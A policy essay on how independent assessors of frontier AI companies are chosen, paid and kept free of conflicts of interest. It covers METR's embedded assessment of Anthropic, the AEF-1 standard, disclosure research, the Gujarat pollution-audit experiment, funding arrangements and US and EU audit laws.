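Deeper access helps with missing evidence and, to some extent, with weak tests, but it makes the assessor depend more on the company for future access. Gyges argues that METR also has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money may ease the staffing problem, but it doesn't give METR a right to enter a company's offices.

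In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over what to test and how from control over the computers, funding and models that the tests require, which somebody else may hold. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, they found that evaluators with only the first kind of control were at most partly independent. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

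These evaluators were mostly short of resources and were not investigating a powerful host, so they are only loosely comparable to METR. Still, Adan and colleagues offer a useful test of independence, which is whether an evaluator could repeat the work later without anyone's permission. The Future of Life Institute could publish another AI Safety Index even if every company objected, but METR could not repeat its November assessment unless Anthropic gave it access again.

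Giving assessors access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and a company could legitimately cite that risk as a reason to share less.

Even so, deeper access is probably worth the dependence it brings. Suppose an outside panel has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem and would always report it, while an embedded evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it but would report it plainly only 80% of the time, for fear of losing access. The public would have a 20% chance of learning about the problem from the panel and a 56% chance from the embedded evaluator. The panel would do better only if the embedded evaluator kept quiet about more than 71% of what it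 found.

These numbers are made up, and they leave out one way the embedded evaluator can do more harm. When a panel working from public documents finds nothing, readers know how little it could see. But if an embedded evaluator plays down a problem, its access makes its favourable report more convincing, and a company could use that report to reassure customers or regulators who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

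A company can reduce this danger by admitting more than one evaluator, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. An evaluator that softened a finding would then risk having another publish it in full. This safeguard works only if their assignments overlap. If one organisation examines biological risks and another examines monitoring, each is the only outsider that has seen its part of the evidence.

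## Do disclosure and recusal rules work?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can decide which of its own people do the work and what it tells readers about their interests, though it can't control what the company shows it. Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it. Recusal takes the conflicted person off the job, which is safer, but their expertise is harder to replace in a field with few experts.

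### The evaluators' own rules

The most detailed rules are in AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued on 4 December 2025. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

All three also helped write it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as its first author, and its other authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. Professions often write their own rules because outsiders may not know where the problems are, but people who write rules for themselves have a reason to write ones they can already meet.

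| Subject | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|
| Control (section 2.2) | The company under test did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Conflict policy (section 2.3) | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it |
| Shares (section 2.4) | The evaluator discloses relevant holdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator and shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly |
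| Employment (section 2.4) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor |
| Methods and publication | The evaluator decides the scope and methods and how to present the results |

The rules on shares and employment call only for disclosure. Under those rules alone, an evaluator could let a current employee of the company work on the evaluation, provided it told readers.

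The rule on control is also narrow. Its wording, that a company "did not exercise" control, seems to leave out power that a company had but never used. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one company could argue that the company had never told it what to do.

A ban on control doesn't rule out fees either. Transluce's policy, which it wrote to be consistent with AEF-1, lets it charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to do the same. Transluce is stricter than AEF-1 on employment, however. It recuses anyone who works for a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it requires employees, board members and contractors to report potential conflicts.

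As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 also requires that evaluators have enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and at least the ability to ask the model any question they like.

The Forum's September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, which by Transluce's count has more than 200 signatories, makes demands of the companies as well. Besides the rules on ownership, payment and editorial control, the AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to:

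- admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree
- keep non-disclosure agreements narrow, and let evaluators speak freely to the board
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar work
- protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

Nobody enforces these conditions, and early arrangements don't meet all of them. In the November 2026 assessment, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the letter allows. Anthropic's stated reason may well fit the letter's permitted grounds, but the agreement did not limit redactions to those grounds. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

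METR's test asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This can catch ties that are not on any checklist, but METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment badly underestimated their own bias. METR could instead ask real outsiders, by showing one group of readers an assessment with the disclosure and another group the same assessment without it, then comparing how far each group trusted the result.

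### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In December 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He described a hypothetical evaluator who has left an AI company and given his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

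However, AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, so an honest evaluator in this position would have to disclose all of them. The missing questions still matter because people often don't recognise their own conflicts, and because an evaluator who would rather not mention a tie can answer every question truthfully without disclosing it.

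Bak-Coleman is right that the employment question has no look-back period. Someone who left OpenAI last month could evaluate OpenAI today and truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals goes back 36 months. The METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI would have had to declare that job to *PNAS*, but it does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist for the METR report he worked on.

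His criticism about competitors is only partly right. AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar its rivals from doing so, so in principle Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. But the employment question does cover direct competitors, and an evaluator must disclose a stake that a competitor holds in it. The bigger difference from medicine is in what happens after disclosure. On the cardiology guideline panels of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, a member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

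AEF-1 counts shares held by a spouse or dependant, but it has no specific question about those held by a brother, parent or close friend. Its employment question covers only the evaluation staff, so it would not have prompted anyone to disclose the marriage between an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in and a future board member of OpenAI's foundation. Grant-makers in the same small community have gone further. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long Term Future Fund, required a fund member to withdraw over a romantic relationship with an applicant, even if it had ended within the past year.

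Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy allows this, since its disclosure rule covers donors who work for AI developers but not those who only invest in them.

His remaining criticism, that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, is correct, but a checklist can't easily fix the problem. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, while the temptation comes from the prospect of the next one. Even if every evaluator that needs inside access disclosed this hope, readers couldn't tell which ones had let it influence their work. The Forum's letter comes closer to addressing this with its condition on retaliation, but it mentions lawsuits and funding, not the renewal of access.

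### Job talks during an assessment

While METR was assessing Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks in the process notes of its published assessment. It also answered no to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, accurately, because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic.

METR followed its policy of disclosing unresolved conflicts and went beyond the checklist's specific requirements, but the evaluator still took part in the assessment.

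Other professions would probably have handled this differently. The international code of ethics for accountants requires audit firms to make team members report job negotiations with a client, and lists removal from the team as one possible remedy. A US federal employee who is negotiating a job with an organization can commit a crime by working on a matter that affects its finances.

Research on credit ratings suggests that the prospect of a job can either bias an evaluator's work or improve it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts who went to work for companies they had rated tended to inflate those companies' ratings shortly before leaving. But Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, so the hope of a job there could encourage good work. An AI company might likewise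 want to hire the evaluator who found its worst vulnerability.

Readers of METR's assessment had to rely heavily on its team's judgment, so many reasonable outsiders would probably trust it less if they learned that one team member might soon work for Anthropic. Whether they would trust it materially less depends on what that person did. The conflict would matter less if the person checked calculations than if they decided how to interpret the evidence.

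### How people respond to disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins. They saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received advice from another student who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

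Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess | Guess below advice by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

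Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4.00, so the average guess was still $1.33 higher. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure made the advice worse because advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once guessers had fair warning, and may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount.

The students were strangers who had no reputation to protect and could not refuse the conflict. An AI evaluator publishes under its own name and hopes to be believed in the future, so an obvious exaggeration would hurt it much more. The finding that people discount too little may carry over better to AI assessments, since their readers know even less than the students did about how much to discount.

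Later experiments found that disclosure can help. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers have a strong duty to put clients first.

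Disclosure can also make readers distrust good evidence. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named an industry funder as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous.

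*Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts, in which a medical journal showed authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures to some reviewers and withheld them from others. The disclosures had no detectable effect on the reviewers' scores.

For AI assessments, disclosure may therefore help most before anyone reads the report, by giving evaluators a reason to avoid ties they would be embarrassed to publish. It also lets critics investigate. Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR had disclosed them. An evaluator that kept quiet about similar talks would have escaped his criticism, so the most open evaluators can look the most conflicted. This is a good argument for asking every evaluator the same specific questions.

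### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal spares readers from having to judge how much to discount a conflicted assessor's findings, but it needs a clear threshold. The *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, counts it as a conflict if an assessor receives more than £5,000 a year from an applicant's organisation or owns any shares in a company named in the application. Transluce recuses staff who have a "significant" financial interest, but its policy doesn't define the word.

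The main drawback of recusal is lost expertise. METR's November team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, so recusing one full-time member would have removed 40% of it. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, may respond to a conflict with anything from telling the other approvers to taking the investigator off the grant, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Under its draft policy, the Long Term Future Fund would keep recusals rare and, in return, be very open about conflicts.

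These compromises are sensible for a small field, but they weaken the rules most in areas with the fewest experts. An evaluator could also too easily claim that nobody else can do the work.

Some rules exclude conflicted people only from the most influential roles, so fewer people have to be recused. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but would require only disclosure from the rest of the team. The lead has the most say over what the team examines and concludes. But a junior auditor who reads thousands of records and decides which to pass on can also affect the result, since the lead may never see the rest. A second person could recheck a sample of that work, much as Transluce's policy allows extra scrutiny in place of recusal.

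A cooling-off period covers jobs at the assessed company before and after the assessment. Making assessors wait a year before joining the company would make the prospect of a job there less tempting. A similar wait before former employees could assess the company would give old loyalties or grudges time to fade and stop them from assessing their own recent work.

A year's wait would also leave much of what former employees know about a company's weak points out of date. In the meantime, a former OpenAI employee could assess other companies, though anyone who had kept OpenAI shares would have a reason to be hard on its rivals.

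A ban on moving to AI companies would also make it harder to recruit evaluators. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly for staff with AI companies, whose pay offers are rising rapidly. Fewer people would accept a job at METR if it also barred them from their best-paid alternative for a year.

When an auditor takes a senior job at a client, American accounting law restricts the audit firm. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm cannot audit a public company if one of the company's top executives or financial officers worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year.

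This rule could backfire if AI regulators copied it without limiting it to a few senior posts. An AI company could disqualify a critical evaluator for a year by hiring one of the evaluator's staff, and few others are qualified to take over. A safer rule would require staff to report any job talks with a company at once and stop working on its assessment, while the rest of the team carried on.

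## Who should choose, pay and supervise the assessors?

Even under strict disclosure and recusal rules, an AI company can still decide which assessor to hire, what to pay and whether to hire it again. Someone else, such as a regulator or a common fund, could make those decisions instead. The best evidence on the effects of that change comes from pollution auditing in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

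Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably never took all the measurements.

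With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
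3. Staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked ordinary audits by repeating readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported only 7% of those factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where a factory would pass without attracting attention.

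Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 of a standard deviation, with the largest falls at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator was willing to act on bad results, and had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

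Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another, because rechecks do little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is less than the cost of measuring. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A government that adopted only random assignment couldn't assume that false reports would fall by 80%.

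The invented evaluation firm that stood to lose $500,000 in expected profit by writing a harsh report illustrates how two of the changes would work. If a lottery decided who got the next job, the firm would have the same chance of future work however harsh its report was, so it would no longer expect to lose the $500,000 by writing a harsh one.

Suppose instead that the company still hired the firm, but a supervisor had a 20% chance of repeating any evaluation. If the supervisor always spotted a weakness the firm had played down, the firm's chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 28%. With $2 million to lose, its expected loss from a mild report would be $560,000, slightly more than it would gain. But if the supervisor spotted fewer than five in six of those weaknesses, the firm would still expect to earn more from a mild report.

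Rechecking would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. The colleges could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants in the same way. A supervisor could similarly check an AI evaluator's benchmark scores by rerunning the tests. A judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate is much harder to check, because a second honest team might disagree. If pay depended on matching the second team, evaluators would be tempted to guess its opinion instead of giving their own.

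Gujarat also had more auditors to assign. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, far more than the number of organisations that can assess a frontier AI company from the inside.

### Five ways to arrange it

The main arrangements available to governments and AI companies differ in who chooses the assessor and who pays. A country could combine several.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Precedent | Main weakness |
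|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays with professional rules | The company | The company | Financial audits; Gujarat's old system | A lenient assessor wins more work |
| Common fund | A clearinghouse | The companies, through a fee | Gujarat's new system | Companies may refuse to join |
| Overseer of auditors | The company, from auditors the overseer accepts | The company | The US accounting board | The overseer needs scarce experts too |
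| Philanthropy | The assessor offers, and the company admits it | Donors | METR | Donors may have stakes in AI, and the company can refuse entry |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | UK AI Security Institute | Governments have their own interests |

### Letting companies hire their own auditors

Having the audited company pay is the easiest arrangement to set up because it needs no new agency, and it makes the company bear the cost of the risks it creates. Supporters usually point to accounting. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects independent AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms.

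Gujarat's old system had quite strict professional rules meant to keep such auditors honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. The rules did little because hardly anyone checked the readings. The regulator already believed the reports were unreliable, so its staff mostly reviewed them as a formality.

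Accounting firms in rich countries have stronger reasons to report accurately than those auditors did. Investors can sue them, and a large firm has so many clients that losing one rarely threatens it. If one client left, an accounting firm with 500 equally valuable clients would lose 0.2% of its revenue, while an AI auditor with five would lose 20%. The AI auditor would therefore be much more tempted to go easy on a client, even under the same professional rules.

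Price competition can also drive out careful work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Established auditors have a commercial reason to want rules that keep out cheap rivals, but the piece describes what happened in Gujarat, where the usual price of an audit was too low to pay for the measurements.

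A minimum standard for audits would help, as long as somebody checks that auditors meet it. But a company could still hire the most lenient auditor who meets the standard.

### A common fund that assigns the assessor

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would have a clearinghouse choose and pay auditors instead of individual AI companies. The US government would set up the clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards. It would assign an auditor to each audit and pay for the work with fees from AI companies that opted in. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want steady funding to help new audit firms enter the market.

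The plan resembles the first two changes in Gujarat, and the industry may be open to it. Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

Similar ideas have struggled in practice. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex bonds, so that issuers could no longer pick the most generous agency. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

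An opt-in fee is easier for companies to accept than a tax, but it lets the companies with the most to hide stay out. It could also shift the problem of repeat business from the auditors to the clearinghouse. If five companies paid equal fees and one threatened to leave after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse could lose a fifth of its income. Its managers might then favour gentler auditors, even though no auditor depended on any one company.

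A compulsory fee would solve this. Failing that, governments could buy AI only from companies that take part, which would make leaving expensive.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. If a lottery assigned biosecurity experts to examine a company's computer security, their reports would be independent but useless, so the clearinghouse would have to draw from the groups qualified for each subject. Some subjects might have only one qualified group. The clearinghouse would then have no choice of evaluator, but the company still couldn't punish that group by ending its contract.

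Companies would also want protection against an evaluator that leaks secrets or works for a rival. They could be allowed to object to an assigned evaluator if they gave a reason, and the clearinghouse would decide whether to accept the objection. If they didn't have to give a reason, they could reject evaluators until they got one they liked.

A company can also give up some control without a new law by paying in advance. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, through a trust from which it can't take money back. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore can't withhold a payment because it dislikes a ruling. But when the money runs out, the board needs Meta to provide more.

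### Supervising the auditors

A government can inspect auditors' work instead of changing who hires them. The US Congress took this approach to accounting in 2002, after large frauds at companies including Enron. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The board gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies, so it doesn't depend on any of them choosing to pay.

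Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the same law gave the job of hiring them to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% at the four largest firms.

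These figures overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But the failure rates are high for a profession that had been inspected for about twenty years, so setting up an overseer for AI auditors wouldn't by itself make them reliable. The inspections did find weaknesses that investors could not have seen themselves.

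An overseer's staff can have conflicts of interest too. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees, some of whom had moved to KPMG or wanted to. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for using this information and because its staff had cheated on training exams.

The board is also vulnerable to political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision. The chair of the SEC also asked the board's chair to resign that year.

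An overseer could be especially useful in AI because much of the evidence is confidential. Its inspectors could read unredacted reports and tell the public whether the evidence justified the conclusions, without revealing that evidence. They could also stop auditors from claiming a higher assurance level than their access supported.

The overseer would be hard to staff. Its inspectors would have to understand frontier models well enough to criticise the work of METR or Apollo Research, and most people who can do that already work for an AI company or an evaluator. There are also so few auditors that the overseer could be larger than the profession it supervises. A government could avoid creating a new body by giving the job to its existing AI institute, but an institute that also tests models would then be judging its competitors.

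No such overseer exists for AI yet. The closest is AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing but has no authority over auditors. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Donors and insurers

Donations allow evaluators to work without fees from companies or permission from a government. They can start quickly and study dangers that no customer would pay to investigate. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests household products, has used a similar model for decades. Its money comes mainly from subscriptions and donations, and it buys the products from ordinary shops to test them.

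An AI evaluator can do much the same with a public model by paying the normal price to use it, but it can't buy access to an unreleased one. Many of the largest donors also have wealth invested in AI companies. A foundation could make an evaluator less dependent on it by giving several years' money in advance and having no say over what the evaluator studies, but no donor can give an evaluator the right to enter a company.

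An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls for oversight that is independent of both governments and corporations. It proposes that oversight boards, civil-society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users act together as counterweights. It cites OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions aren't public, to show the limits of internal oversight. A mix of outside bodies would be harder for a company or government to control than a single one, but each would need funding and a way to see what happens inside the companies.

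Insurers might be better funders than donors, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Insurers of AI companies would have a similar reason to want accurate assessments of common accidents whose costs they can cover, but less reason to care about the worst disasters, which no insurer could pay for.

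### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need an AI company's money, and its staff can have the security clearance to test models for dangerous knowledge about weapons. A government could also legally require companies to cooperate. The UK and US institutes have mostly relied on voluntary agreements instead, so a company that disliked their findings could stop giving them early access to its models.

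Government testers often need to keep their questions secret, since a company that saw them could train a model to pass. MINT Research describes a trial involving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. According to Google DeepMind staff, in this trial "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The partners published the method but no score for the model, so outsiders could judge only how the test worked. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a very old model, instead of a frontier one.

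Governments also want things from the AI industry. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute is part of a government that hopes Anthropic will help the UK economy, though the institute may still judge Anthropic's models as strictly as any other company's.

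In June 2025, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said CAISI would guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick cited the result as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

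CAISI's findings may well have been correct, but its department also promotes American companies, so a harsh CAISI report on OpenAI deserves more weight than a harsh one on DeepSeek. Institutes from several countries could test the same model and publish separate results, and any disagreement between the results would expose some national bias.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing because federal agencies are exposed to political pressure. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the agencies' independence and expertise, and that neutral technical oversight by those agencies will become much harder. Under their proposal, private firms would do the technical work under government supervision. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted an easier audit for a favoured company could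 pressure the people who assign the auditors.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* questions the common assumption that the executive branch will house technical expertise and oversight. It argues that institutions should keep working when parts of them fail, as an aeroplane can land after losing an engine. For AI assessments, this is a reason to fund both private evaluators and government institutes, even if they duplicate some work.

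### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most laws that deal with outside assessment of frontier AI either don't require it or let the company choose the assessor.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; companies sign voluntarily | Required for systemic risks, with two exceptions | The company |
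| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 | The Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Annual audit | The company |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Not required, but companies must disclose their use of outside evaluators | The company |
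| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; due to take effect in January 2027 | No annual audit | Not applicable |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary | Government access before release | The government |

The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies that make general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

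Signatories don't need outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when, for the risk in question, the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing model that meets the Code's conditions. The company makes this comparison itself, so if it wrongly thinks its model is safe, it could skip the evaluation that might have revealed the mistake.

The second exception covers companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could make its search fail by offering a low fee or strict confidentiality terms. The Code doesn't make anyone else responsible for finding an evaluator.

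Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's documents are insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also fine a company that refuses access. None of the American laws in the table lets a public body choose an assessor whom the company must accept.

The experts may come from the EU's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers. Unlike the UN panel's members, they must also publish declarations of interests. These are good rules for outside assessors, but the Commission still has to use its power, and it may hesitate to confront American companies during a trade dispute.

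Illinois was the first US state to require audits of AI developers. Large developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers therefore pay their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

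Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

The audit may also be narrower than it sounds. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a weak one.

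The state will have some information that doesn't depend on the auditor. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A state official who noticed that an audit left out a reported incident could ask the auditor why.

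California and New York require developers to publish similar frameworks, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state requires annual audits. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Under the later SB 53, developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, even if they used none.

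Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as the start of a common model for state regulation. If other states copy Illinois, they will probably copy its way of hiring auditors too. Illinois has until January 2028 to try a better method. It could keep charging developers for the audit but have a public official draw the auditor from an approved list, and pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work each year. This would be much closer to the scheme that worked in Gujarat.

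### Voluntary commitments and Amodei's proposal

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

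Outsiders can't judge how independent the testing is without information about the framework, which the administration was still refusing to release in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate set of voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies would review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

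Sending reports to directors could help if managers would otherwise suppress them. But directors owe their position to the company's owners and may want a model released as much as the managers do.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Both criticisms apply to the choice of assessor as well as to what an audit covers.

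Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of this to become law. On 30 November, he set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Of the other two, one would stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself (recursive self-improvement), and the other would slow progress at the frontier more generally.

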